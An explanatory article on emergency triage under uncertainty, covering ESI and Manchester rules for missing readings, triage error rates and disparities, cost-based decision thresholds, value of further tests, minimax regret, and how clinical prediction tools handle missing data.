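# Decision support under uncertainty: how predictive tools for triage can prompt caution when data are poor

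## Triage, its two errors and how ordinary rules handle doubt

Decision support under uncertainty means advising people, usually with software, on cases about which they have little information. A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. In a hospital, it might estimate the chance that a new arrival will need intensive care. The software can produce a number for a case with almost no data as easily as for a well-documented one, and the number alone does not show which kind of case it came from. Much the same problem arises in child protection, policing and weather warnings.

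Triage, the sorting of people by how urgently they need attention, usually happens before anyone has a diagnosis. More than 8 million people a year come to Australian emergency departments, and the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), written for the nurses who sort them, describes rapid decisions on limited information, often in a noisy room with frequent interruptions. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), who reviewed 27 studies of digital and AI-assisted triage, similarly describe conventional triage as a clinician's judgement applied to whatever information is available at first contact. The tools in their review are meant to improve on that judgement by predicting outcomes such as deterioration, critical illness and admission to hospital.

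For example, a 57-year-old man walks in breathless after several days of coughing. He is wheezing, but he can talk in whole sentences, he has no chest pain and his pulse is steady. Nobody has yet used a pulse oximeter, a small sensor clipped to the finger, to estimate how much oxygen his blood is carrying. He may have a heavy cold, or he may have pneumonia that will put him in intensive care by the evening. The nurse has to give him a place in the queue without knowing which.

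### Who pays for each mistake

Under-triage means giving a case a lower urgency than it needs, and over-triage means giving it a higher one. According to the Department of Health and Aged Care, under-triage risks harm to the patient, while over-triage risks harm to the other people waiting. If the man has pneumonia and goes to the back of the queue, his own treatment is delayed, but if he has a cold and takes the next bed, somebody else in the waiting room waits longer.

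How long a one-step triage mistake delays care depends on the scale. In Australia, patients in category 2 should wait no more than 10 minutes for care and those in category 3 no more than 30, so wrongly placing a category 2 patient in category 3 can delay care by 20 minutes. On the British scale, the same mistake can delay it by 50 minutes.

Harm from under-triage is also easier to see than harm from over-triage. If a patient collapses after a nurse has under-triaged him, his case will probably lead to a review. A patient delayed by over-triage is one of a dozen people who waited a bit longer that night, and staff may never connect the delay with its cause. Over-triage does almost no harm in an empty department, but in a full one it can defeat its own purpose, because a high category gives a patient little priority when most of the others waiting have one too.

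A conservative choice guards against the worse of the two errors. In triage this usually means escalation, which is moving a case to a higher urgency, a more expert person or a fuller assessment. How strongly to favour the conservative choice depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Triage scales had caution built in well before machine learning reached the emergency department. Two American emergency physicians devised the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in 1998, and it needs only a sheet of paper. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments now use it.

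The nurse answers four questions in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For other patients, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource they will use, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous drugs. Two or more make level 3, one makes level 4 and none makes level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if an adult's heart rate is above 100 beats a minute, breathing rate is above 20 breaths a minute or oxygen saturation is below 92%.

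The breathless man does not need a lifesaving intervention, but he might be high-risk. For mild or moderate respiratory distress, the handbook advises measuring the breathing rate and oxygen saturation before deciding. If the nurse skips this step, the man will be placed at level 3 because he needs blood tests and a chest X-ray, and the nurse can then correct the mistake only at the final question. The Emergency Nurses Association works through a similar case, a 57-year-old man who has been coughing for days and at first seems to have ordinary pneumonia or a virus. He is moved up to level 2 after his readings show 26 breaths a minute and 90% oxygen saturation.

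This prompt is at least two decades old. Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues (2005) told nurses in *Appendix B. ESI Triage Algorithm, v. 4* to consider raising a patient to level 2 when any one vital sign passed its limit. Passing the limit prompts a second look but does not decide the level. In another of the handbook's examples, a woman of 34 with abdominal pain stays at level 3 even though her heart rate is 102; her other readings are normal.

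It is harder to say how much the prompt helps. The handbook cites an Iranian study of 551 patients whom staff had moved from level 3 to level 2, 97.8% of whom had a fast pulse or fast breathing. We can't tell from this figure how many patients left at level 3 should also have been moved up, or whether those who were moved did better as a result.

When a reading is missing, the association's main instruction is to take it. Unless the patient is close to death, the nurse should carry out an assessment with a full set of vital signs before assigning any level, because a patient without them is at risk of under-triage, especially when the symptoms look mild. If a patient is plainly very ill and taking the measurements would delay treatment, the nurse can leave them until later. This is sensible because no reading would give such a patient a low priority.

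Nurses cannot always get missing information in the time available, and the handbook has a default for one such case. A confused or drowsy patient with no known history may have been that way for years, or may have just become so because of low oxygen or low blood sugar. The nurse is to assume that the confusion is new and assign level 2.

A complete set of readings can still be poor data. Beta blockers, a common class of heart drug, can keep the pulse down when falling blood pressure should raise it, and steroids can mute the body's response to an infection. The handbook gives the example of a 72-year-old woman with chronic lung disease who comes in with an infected cat bite. Her saturation of 91% is normal for her, and her lung disease could also explain her fast pulse and breathing. The association still assigns her to level 2 because she takes inhaled steroids, which could mask the signs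 of a serious infection.

The rules for changing a level also favour caution. Between the first assessment and the doctor's, the association accepts only a change to a more urgent level, and only because the patient's condition has changed. It warns that colleagues sometimes press the triage nurse to assign a less urgent level because the department is full, a habit it calls dangerous and not uncommon. The current edition drops older wording that had led nurses to consider free beds when assigning level 2. The level is meant to describe the patient's risk, not the department's capacity to respond to it. This separation is also useful in software, because a risk estimate that already factors in bed availability is very hard to check.

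### The Manchester system and the unanswered question

The other scale with an explicit rule about gaps comes from Manchester, where a group of emergency doctors and nurses began work on a common method in 1994. *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006) describes the method. The nurse chooses one of 50 charts according to the patient's main complaint and reads down it from the most dangerous signs to the least. The first sign the patient has sets the category: red for immediate care, orange for care within 10 minutes, yellow within 60, green within 120 and blue within 240. The nurse does not try to make a diagnosis, because the encounter is too short.

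On the chart for breathless adults the man's missing reading matters a great deal. If his saturation on ordinary air is below 90%, he is orange. From 90% up to 95% he is yellow. At 95% or above, provided that he can blow hard enough into a peak-flow meter and nothing else on the chart applies, his wheeze leaves him green. One number that nobody has measured separates a wait of ten minutes from a wait of two hours. (The cut-offs are partly convention. At 91% an ESI nurse would be thinking about level 2, while the 2006 Manchester chart gives yellow, the third category.)

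When a nurse working down a chart from top to bottom skips a question they cannot answer, the effect is the same as answering "no", and the patient moves to a lower category. This is most likely on a busy shift, when slow measurements such as blood glucose and peak flow are left for a second nurse to take later. To prevent it, Mackway-Jones and colleagues drew a "risk limit" across many of the charts, which marks the lowest category a patient can have while any necessary observation is outstanding. For breathless children the limit is between orange and yellow, so no child can be yellow, green or blue until the nurse has specifically excluded every red and orange sign. Mackway-Jones and colleagues acknowledge in their book that this may take longer than the first assessment allows.

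In effect, the rule treats an orange sign as present until someone rules it out, but it does not do the same for red signs. This causes some temporary over-triage. For example, a child with a slight wheeze stays in the orange category until someone measures their oxygen saturation.

In *MTS Bericht international inkl. Updates*, Krey and von Trzebiatowski (2025) told a nursing conference in Graz that the fourth edition of the manual, then due in the first half of 2026, drops the risk limit because it is confusing. The new edition puts the signs on every chart in one consistent order, which should make the limit unnecessary, and training will state that nurses may not skip a sign. This replaces a rule for handling gaps in the assessment with a ban on gaps. The new rule is easier to teach and probably easier to audit. It seems less helpful to a nurse who has no working oximeter, though the revised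 definitions partly address this problem. The entry for high blood sugar with ketosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, gains a list of clinical signs, apparently for cases where nobody can take the measurement, and the oxygen entries gain a reminder to look at other symptoms.

The Manchester group also considered bringing its vital-sign limits closer to those of NEWS2, a score that adds up points from several measurements, and found no strong evidence for doing so. One consideration Krey and von Trzebiatowski give is that a single abnormal value in the Manchester system is supposed to raise the priority on its own. Such a trigger still works with half the readings missing, while a total score comes out too low unless someone chooses values to fill the gaps.

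### How often people get the level wrong

Nurses who use these scales still often assign the wrong level. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which accuracy with the ESI was 59%, and one in which it was about 43% for identifying high-risk patients, the judgment that decides the breathless man's level. It also cites research in which up to 31% of patients with abdominal pain received too low an urgency level, rising to 52.1% among those over 80. Experience alone does not fix this. In a 2022 study, more experienced nurses tended to under-triage and less experienced ones to over-triage.

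The Manchester system makes both errors. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) compared its performance across three settings. In children, its sensitivity, the share of truly urgent patients it placed in an urgent category, ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, so in the weakest setting it placed about one urgent child in three too low. Its specificity, the share of non-urgent patients it placed in a non-urgent category, ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. In all three settings, it separated urgent from non-urgent patients least well among the oldest. Because the same charts gave such different results, part of the error presumably comes from how each department uses them and which patients it sees.

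All these figures depend on a standard for the correct triage level, but urgency can't be measured directly. The Manchester group spent considerable time looking for "sentinel diagnoses", final diagnoses that would show afterwards whether the triage had been correct, but gave up. One patient with a sprained ankle may arrive in severe pain and another with the same injury in none, so the same diagnosis can warrant different priorities. Published error rates are therefore best read as approximate, and comparisons between studies that used different standards are even less precise.

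The largest recent count of triage errors covers children who came to 15 US emergency departments with behavioural-health symptoms. HealthDay (2026) reported that Jennifer Hoffmann of Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago and colleagues had usable data on 74,564 visits. Staff chose the appropriate triage level in 34.4% of them, over-triaged 57.1% and under-triaged 8.5%.

That is nearly seven cases of over-triage for each case of under-triage, which suggests strong caution. Some of this caution may come from the rules rather than the nurses. The ESI handbook places every suicidal, homicidal, psychotic or violent patient at level 2, so if these departments used the ESI, as most in the country do, many children would have been rated more urgent automatically. But staff were also failing to distinguish urgent children from the others. If they had judged urgency well and then chosen a higher level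 to be safe, under-triage should have been rare, yet it occurred in 8.5% of visits, or more than 6,000.

The errors varied by race, ethnicity, language and age. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of under-triage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic patients as for non-Hispanic White patients, 1.28 times as high for non-Hispanic Black patients, and 1.31 times as high for families who preferred Spanish to English. Black patients also had 1.17 times the odds of over-triage. The largest gap was between age groups, with children aged 5 to 9 having more than four times the odds of over-triage of those aged 10 to 14.

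Hoffmann named implicit bias as a possible cause, which is consistent with a study cited in the ESI handbook in which Black patients in the US veterans' health system received less urgent scores than White patients. But Black children had higher odds of both errors, and a simple tendency to take them less seriously should have reduced over-triage. This suggests that staff may also have assessed these children less accurately in general. With Spanish-speaking families, some of the errors could come from information lost across the language barrier, though the summary figures are not enough to separate that from bias. Hoffmann suggested that automated tools might make triage scores more objective, but added that they need further testing. A tool built to reproduce past triage levels would also reproduce these errors.

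### Chance and missing knowledge

Moving the threshold between two triage levels reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both at once requires more information about the patient, which can resolve only part of the doubt.

Doubt about the breathless man comes partly from missing knowledge and partly from chance. The nurse has no oxygen reading and may not know whether he has ever been in intensive care with asthma. More data would reduce this part of the doubt, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. The part due to chance, called aleatoric uncertainty, would remain. Among a hundred men with the same age, history, readings and X-ray, some will get worse overnight and others will go home, and nobody at the triage desk could have told them apart.

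Invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose that 10 in every 100 men who arrive like this need urgent treatment. Twenty of the 100 have low oxygen, and 8 of those 20 need urgent treatment. Only 2 of the other 80 do. Before anyone measures this man's oxygen, the right estimate of his chance of needing urgent treatment is 10%. Afterwards it is either 40% or 2.5%, either of which is far more useful to the nurse.

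Another patient, a woman, also has an estimated risk of 10%, but she has had every test the triage desk can offer. The nurse's next step with the man is to put the sensor on his finger, whereas with the woman it is to decide whether 10% is enough for a bed. If the screen shows only "10%" for both, it leaves out what the nurse most needs to know, which is whether there is still something to measure.

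The rules in the triage manuals mostly deal with missing knowledge. The ESI's full set of vital signs, its default for confusion and the Manchester risk limit are all ways to obtain that knowledge or to keep patients safe without it. The Department of Health and Aged Care extends the idea to people whom no one has assessed. It advises a nurse with too many competing tasks to call for help, because "the unknown, pre-triage patient in the waiting room may be a high risk".

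The manuals are less useful against chance, apart from their general preference for the more urgent category and the advice to look again. Australian departments have policies for repeating triage once the recommended waiting time has run out. Half an hour later, the nurse can see whether the man has got worse, so some of what was chance when he arrived is now visible. Better equipment also helps, since a quick blood test can reveal a difference between two patients that used to look like luck.

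Knowledge can also be missing from the data used to build a decision-support tool. The nurse may have every reading for the man she is assessing, but the tool's developers may have had records of very few patients like him. The tool's estimate may then be badly off, and nothing on his chart would show it.

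## When uncertainty should change the decision

Whether a 10% risk justifies giving the fully tested woman a bed depends on how bad each mistake would be. The severity of the mistakes determines the decision threshold, the estimated risk above which the nurse should escalate.

### Setting the threshold

Let p be the chance that a patient is an emergency. Let C_under be the cost of leaving an emergency in the queue, and C_over the cost of escalating somebody who did not need it. If the nurse leaves the patient in the queue, the expected cost, meaning the average over many patients like this one, is p × C_under. If she escalates, it is (1 − p) × C_over. Escalation has the lower expected cost when

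p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Suppose a missed emergency does 20 times as much harm as a needless escalation. The threshold for escalating is then 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the woman is given a bed. Of 21 patients exactly at the threshold, one on average has an emergency, and missing it does as much harm as needlessly escalating the other 20.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) credits the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer with first deriving this threshold, in 1975. Machine-learning researchers know it from a 2001 paper on "cost-sensitive learning". Doctors commonly use thresholds like this. In 2009, the American Society of Clinical Oncology recommended considering a preventive drug for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer was above 1.66%. Under the formula, that threshold implies that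 failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating one who will not, whether or not anyone intended that ratio.

C_under includes only the harm that escalation would have prevented, so a patient who would do equally badly in either queue adds nothing to it, however ill. C_over has to include the delay to everyone else waiting, and the length of that delay can't be read from the patient's own chart.

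The ratio of 20 to 1 is invented, and sensible people would disagree about the real one. The threshold is 9.1% at 10 to 1 and 2.0% at 50 to 1. People do not always have to resolve this disagreement. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis*, a paper on setting priorities in health care, recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the answer changes. For the woman at 10%, any ratio above 9 to 1 gives the same decision.

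### Two patients with the same average risk

Two patients might each have a 3% risk. Patient A's figure is precise. Patient B's is an average, because he has an 80% chance of being in a group with a 1% risk and a 20% chance of being in a group with an 11% risk. Most people would want to be more careful with B.

If the nurse must choose between the queue and a bed without learning more, B's wider range gives her no reason to treat him differently from A. Of 100 patients like A, 3 are emergencies on average. Leaving all 100 in the queue gives a total loss of 60, and escalating them all gives a loss of 97. Of 100 patients like B, the 80 at low risk include 0.8 emergencies on average and the 20 at higher risk include 2.2, which also adds up to 3. The losses are the same as for A, so both patients should wait.

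This is because expected loss rises in a straight line with risk. Each extra percentage point adds 0.20 to the expected loss from waiting, so B's small chance of being at 11% and large chance of being at 1% affect the result only through his mean risk. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, make the same point about a clinician choosing between surveillance and aggressive treatment. The clinician can maximise expected welfare by using the mean probability as if it were the true one.

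The mean risk used for the decision has to account for uncertainty in the model's coefficients. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The standard model equation, which does not account for this uncertainty, gives him a risk of 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. When Riley and colleagues refitted the model to many random resamples of its data, his estimates averaged 4.7%, so he would not. Accounting for uncertainty led to less intervention in this case, but it could lead to more for another patient. It matters most for people close to their threshold.

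### What another test is worth

B differs from A once the nurse can find out more. Suppose a test reveals which group B belongs to. If his risk is 1%, he stays in the queue, with an expected loss of 0.20. If it is 11%, he gets a bed, with an expected loss of 0.89. Weighting these losses by their 80% and 20% chances gives an overall expected loss of about 0.34.

| Expected cost | Patient A | Patient B |
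|---|---|---|
| Leave in the queue | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Escalate | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Test for B's group, then choose | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The test is therefore worth up to about 0.26 for B, roughly a quarter of the loss from a needless escalation. The nurse should skip it if the staff time it takes or the delay to care outweighs that benefit. The test is worth nothing for A, because there is no hidden group for it to reveal.

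By contrast, obtaining the breathless man's missing oxygen reading could make it safe to be less cautious. His risk is 10% before the measurement, so without it the nurse should escalate, at an expected loss of 0.90. With the reading, she escalates the 20 in every 100 such men who have low oxygen and leaves the other 80 in the queue, which lowers the average loss to 0.52. She will miss 2 emergencies among those 80 but avoid 78 needless escalations.

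A wide range does not by itself make a test worthwhile. If B's two possible risks were 2% and 4%, he would wait in either case, so finding out which was right would not change the decision. Riley and colleagues built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack using only 500 patients. For one patient, it estimated a 24% risk, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 8% to 58%. That estimate is very imprecise, but with a threshold of 4.8% the decision would be the same anywhere in the interval.

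The same interval can also matter for one person and not for another. In another of their examples, a man's estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he might reasonably decline a biopsy even if his risk is 10%. If he is 40 and otherwise healthy, he might want more information before deciding.

Riley and colleagues suggest working out how much of the uncertainty about a patient's risk lies on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% below and 40% above might be a reason to find out more. This is a useful first check, but it leaves out how far the risk might be from the threshold. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of being at 4% and a 40% chance of being at 5.5%. He looks like a closer call than B, but learning his true risk would save only about 0.06 because neither choice could be very wrong.

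Testing for the illness itself can help even when the risk estimate is precise. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment if the risk is below the "testing" threshold and treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth doing only when the risk falls between them.

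For example, suppose a blood test detects 90% of emergencies, gives a false alarm in 20% of other patients, and takes time and causes delay that count as a loss of 0.1. With the 20-to-1 weighting, the test is worth doing when a patient's risk is between about 1.6% and 25%. Patient A, at 3%, is in that range, and the test would reduce his expected loss by about 0.25. His risk estimate was precise only given the tests he had already had, so a tool that recommends further tests only when its interval is wide would not recommend this one for him.

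### When the estimate itself is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the mean risk is right. Missing data can make it wrong, which is a much better reason for caution than a wide interval.

Suppose a tool fills in the breathless man's missing oxygen reading with a normal value, so it estimates his risk at 2.5% instead of 10% and he stays in the queue. For 100 men like him, staying in the queue would lead to 200 units of harm from missed emergencies, compared with 90 units if all of them were escalated. The remedy is to correct the estimate, ideally using the outcomes of earlier patients who arrived without a reading. The error can also be in the other direction. If nurses usually skip the measurement for people who look well, patients without a reading may be at lower risk than average, and always escalating them would make things worse.

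The interval given with an estimate may not reveal such errors. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), researchers trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied them to the same 100 patients. Larger training samples greatly reduced the variation due to sampling, but the estimates for individual patients still varied widely with the modelling choices and with how and where the data were collected, even among models that performed well across the whole population. An interval based on one dataset and one model leaves out most of this variation. Patients like A, whose risk is known to be 3%, may be rare in practice.

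Lowering the threshold does not reliably fix a bad model. Dominitz and Manski tested this in their 2025 paper with simulated patients in four groups, using a simple linear model that could not fit every possible pattern of risk. The usual formula gave a threshold of 50%. Lowering it to 30% reduced the worst average loss the model could cause, but raising it to 70% reduced that loss by the same amount, so a user who knows only that a model is wrong cannot tell which way to adjust the threshold.

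### Harm that cannot be undone

Another argument for caution is that a missed emergency may end in death, while a needless escalation wastes an hour of bed time. That is a good reason to set C_under high. If 20 is too low for a death, it should be raised, which will lower the threshold for both A and B. Using the permanence of death to justify further caution for B, because B's risk is uncertain, would count it twice.

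Permanence matters separately when more information will arrive later. Suppose the nurse leaves B in the queue and checks him again after half an hour, when it will be clear which group he belongs to. If the delay causes a quarter of the harm of a missed emergency, this plan has an expected harm of about 0.45, lower than that of escalating him now or leaving him in the queue without a second check. Waiting to check again is less useful when the suspected illness does damage quickly.

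The prospect of better information is a reason to prefer whichever choice keeps the other one open. In triage, that might mean giving the patient a bed, or a place in the queue with a fixed time for reassessment. When a tumour may or may not be malignant, the prospect of better information is a reason to wait, because surgery cannot be reversed.

A mistake shared by many patients raises a different problem. Suppose the tool's developers had few records of people like B, so that either all 100 such patients have a 1% risk or all 100 have an 11% risk. Leaving them in the queue means about one missed emergency in the first case and 11 in the second. The average is still 3, so if harms simply add up, the decision doesn't change. But 11 missed emergencies in one department could be more than 11 times as bad as one if they overwhelm the staff or destroy trust in the service, which would justify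 extra caution. A shared mistake also makes investigation more worthwhile, because a single audit could settle the question for all 100 patients.

### When nobody can give the odds

Calculating a mean risk for B requires the 80% and 20% figures. Often a nurse or developer can say only that the risk lies between 1% and 11%, which is not enough to calculate a mean.

One rule for such cases is minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the expected loss from a choice and the expected loss from the best choice given the true risk. Under the rule, clinicians choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If B waits and his risk is really 11%, the regret is 2.20 − 0.89 = 1.31. If he gets a bed and his risk is really 1%, the regret is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. He therefore gets the bed.

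Dominitz and Manski (2026) show that, for an interval of possible risks, this amounts to comparing the interval's midpoint with the threshold. B's midpoint of 6% is above the 4.8% threshold. When nothing is known, the interval runs from 0 to 100% and its midpoint is 50%, so the rule escalates everyone whenever missing an emergency is worse than escalating unnecessarily. The ESI's default for a confused patient with no known history has the same effect.

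Maximin is a more pessimistic rule than minimax regret. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) explains that maximin considers only the worst outcome of each action, while minimax regret compares outcomes with what was achievable. For a risk between 0 and 8%, maximin favors escalation because waiting could lead to a loss of 1.60, while using a bed leads to a loss of at most 1. Minimax regret favors leaving the patient in the queue because the midpoint of the risk range is only 4%.

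According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a planner using minimax regret should divide patients who look the same between two treatments when it is unclear which is better, with shares that depend on the possible regrets. For 100 patients with a risk somewhere between 1% and 11%, the planner would give beds to about 62 and leave 38 in the queue. This limits the damage if either choice is wrong, and comparing the two groups would show which was better. However, it also treats identical patients differently, which would be hard to defend to them.

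The main weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on the ends of the interval. If someone lowers the top of B's range from 11% to 8%, the midpoint falls to 4.5% and B goes back to the queue. The rule also ignores evidence about which values are more likely. If the nurse knows that B is probably at 1%, ignoring that knowledge increases the average loss by 0.37 for each patient like him.

Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose a compromise in which the user gives each possible risk a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. Unlike probabilities, the weights do not have to add up to 1. If the 1% risk has full weight and the 11% risk has half weight, the weighted regret of leaving B in the queue falls to about 0.66, below the 0.79 for escalating him, so he waits. Choosing the weights takes clinical judgement, and the two economists say they don't yet know whether real decision makers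 would find the weights useful.

They also use their framework to examine the precautionary principle, which favours a safe option over one "subject to unfavorable surprises". If most surprises are bad, an analysis of the known risks alone will underestimate the harm from the less familiar choice. For B, a bed becomes the better choice only if surprises add about 1.8 percentage points to his 3% risk. That might be a reasonable assumption for a patient unlike anyone in the tool's records. But it amounts to claiming that the mean is too low, which people can check against what happened to similar patients. Admitting a patient can also lead to bad surprises, such as infections caught in hospital.

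### What caution costs other patients

A rule that escalates every uncertain case can give a bed to the wrong patient. Suppose a well-documented patient, C, has a risk of 4.5%, just below the threshold, so she waits. If B gets the last bed because his data are poor, the department has passed over C for someone with a lower average risk.

C_over therefore cannot be constant. When beds are available, escalating almost any uncertain case makes sense. If crowding raises C_over from 1 to 3 while C_under stays at 20, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 13%, and the woman with the 10% risk no longer gets a bed. A form of escalation that uses fewer resources, such as a quick look by a senior nurse, has a lower threshold and may still be worthwhile for her.

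This does not break the ESI handbook's rule against lowering triage levels when the department is full, as long as crowding affects only who gets the next bed. Staff can then see that the woman is waiting because beds are short, not because anyone thinks she is well. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* treats priorities similarly, by comparing the health gained with the resources used.

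The harm from a wrong decision also differs between patients, so a single threshold for everyone can do harm even when the risk estimates are perfect. Dominitz and Manski (2025) simulated four equal groups whose correct thresholds were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. A correct model caused no regret when each group had its own correct threshold, but its maximum regret was 0.28 with the best single threshold, on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is a state no better than death. Ignoring the predictions and choosing one treatment for each group lowered the maximum regret to 0.20.

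Crowding also makes information more valuable. With C_over at 3, the breathless man's 10% risk is below the threshold, so without an oxygen reading he would wait, at an expected cost of 2.00. Taking the reading and acting on it reduces the expected cost to 0.76. The reading saves 1.24 in the full department, compared with 0.38 in the quieter one, but nurses have the least time to take it when the department is full.

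## Recognising that the data are too poor

A tool can prompt a nurse to take a missing oxygen reading only if the software registers that the reading is missing, and often it doesn't. Before a model calculates a risk, the software turns the patient's record into a row of numbers, and most models need a number in every column. Once the software has filled a blank with an average, the model treats that average exactly as it would a measurement.

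### From the chart to the model

Suppose the breathless man's record goes into such a model. The oxygen column is blank because nobody used the sensor. The recorded breathing rate is 16, but the nurse counted for only a few seconds, and the true rate is 24. He said he had "chest trouble" a few years ago, which might have been asthma, pneumonia or a long cold. The software has only a yes-or-no box for asthma, and nobody ticked it.

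A missing entry in a patient's records is often treated as a "no". *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction*, a plan for a model of heart disease after pregnancy, states this rule explicitly. If a woman's records have no entry for a condition such as diabetes, the model will count her as not having it. That is reasonable when doctors nearly always record the condition. But if a man has no earlier notes at this hospital, the same rule would count him as not having asthma when nobody has asked him about it.

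Contradictions can disappear in the same way. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When a patient has several readings of the same measurement in an hour, the model receives only their median. If someone records the man's oxygen saturation as 97% and then as 85%, the model receives 91%, with no indication that the two readings disagreed.

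*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of 53 papers on heart, brain and muscle recordings, describes a distinction between "vacuity", the absence of evidence, and "dissonance", conflicting evidence. The reviewers suggest that clinicians may find this distinction easier to interpret than the one between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It also seems closer to what a nurse has to do, which is to take a reading if there is none and to find out which is wrong if two disagree.

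A row can also be complete and correct but describe somebody unlike the patients in the training data. The man might have a transplanted lung, while the developers' records came almost entirely from people with ordinary chest infections. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is used on and those it was built on. Shashikumar and colleagues list distribution shift and differences in which values hospitals leave blank as main reasons why sepsis models perform worse at a new hospital.

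### Filling the gap

Imputation means filling in missing values. The simplest methods insert the average or carry forward the patient's last reading. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the other values. Multiple imputation makes several copies of the data, each filled in with different plausible values, so that the differences between copies reflect the uncertainty about the missing values.

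*Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, describes multiple imputation as the usual recommendation during model development. It is harder to use at a triage desk, where patients arrive one at a time and the software may not hold the original data. For tools that must accept incomplete records, *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) recommends either regression imputation or "pattern sub-models", a separate model for each combination of present and missing values. It also advises developers to handle missing values the same way when they build, test and use the model. Pattern sub-models are practical with three measurements, which have 8 possible combinations. The 34 vital signs and laboratory values in COMPOSER have more than 17 billion, and many of those that occur would have too few patients to build a model on.

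An average can fall in the normal range even when many patients have low readings. In the invented figures used so far, a fifth of men like the breathless man have low oxygen. If low readings are about 86% and normal ones about 97%, the average is 94.8%. A model with a cut-off of 92%, built where every man had a reading, would class 94.8% as normal and give the breathless man the same 2.5% estimate as a man with a normal result.

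The correct estimate depends on why the reading is missing. If staff skip readings at random, a man with no reading has a 10% risk of needing urgent treatment. But suppose the nurses in one department skip the men who look well, leaving 500 of every 1,000 unmeasured. If only 10 of those 500 need urgent treatment, the risk for an unmeasured man is 2%.

| | Nurses skip men who look well | Staff skip readings at random |
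|---|---|---|
| True risk of an unmeasured man | 2% | 10% |
| Estimate with the average filled in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Estimate from all such men, ignoring oxygen | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate from unmeasured men in the first department | 2% | 2% |

The average gives nearly the right answer in the first department, but only by luck. In the second, it puts the man below the 4.8% threshold when he should be well above it.

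*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) names the two defensible estimates. A "missingness-unconditional" probability uses only the values that are present, which gives 10% here. A "missingness-conditional" probability also uses the fact that a value is missing, which gives 2% in the first department. A missing value can also raise the estimated risk. In the paper's example, a patient with a head injury may be unable to say whether he takes a blood thinner, so a blank in that column raises the estimated probability of a serious brain injury.

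Filling in an average does less harm if the developers also did it while building the model. Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that, with enough data, a model trained on filled-in values can make the best possible predictions under almost any fixed rule for filling gaps, whatever the reason for the gaps. For example, oximeters usually display whole numbers, so a value of exactly 94.8% is almost always a filled-in one, and a flexible model can learn to treat it as a code for "not measured". It would then estimate 2% in the first department and be wrong in the second for the same reason as a model that used the absence explicitly.

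### When the blank carries information

A missing-value indicator explicitly marks gaps in the data with an extra column that contains 1 if the reading is absent and 0 if it is present. Indicators often work well. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested several methods on hospital records to predict bloodstream infections from central lines, and indicators generally gave the best predictions. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* found no overall benefit in a simulation based on falls among older people, but it filled in missing yes-or-no values only slightly more accurately than guessing would, which may have affected the result. Whether an indicator helps presumably depends on how much staff reveal about a patient by ordering or skipping a test.

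Whether and when a doctor orders a test can reveal a great deal about a patient's health. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, cites research in which the time of a request for a laboratory test often predicted death within three years better than the result did. He also notes that a family doctor may never measure cholesterol in a patient they think is at low risk, so patients without a result tend to be healthier than those with one.

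That pattern lasts only as long as the doctor's habits, which the model itself may change. If the doctor learns that cholesterol counts towards the risk score, she may start to measure it in everyone. Groenwold simulated this with 20,000 artificial patients, about half of whom lacked the one recorded predictor. He measured performance with the c-statistic, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With the original testing habits, a model with an indicator scored 0.699, better than the 0.663 of a model with no missing data, because the decision to test carried extra information.

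When the same values went missing at random instead, the indicator model fell to 0.541, while multiple imputation scored 0.663. When every patient had a measurement, the indicator model ranked them as well as the reference model did but overestimated their risk by about 10 percentage points on average. In the development data, only patients who already seemed at higher risk had been measured. Groenwold chose the simulation to show the effect, so its size in a real hospital could be quite different.

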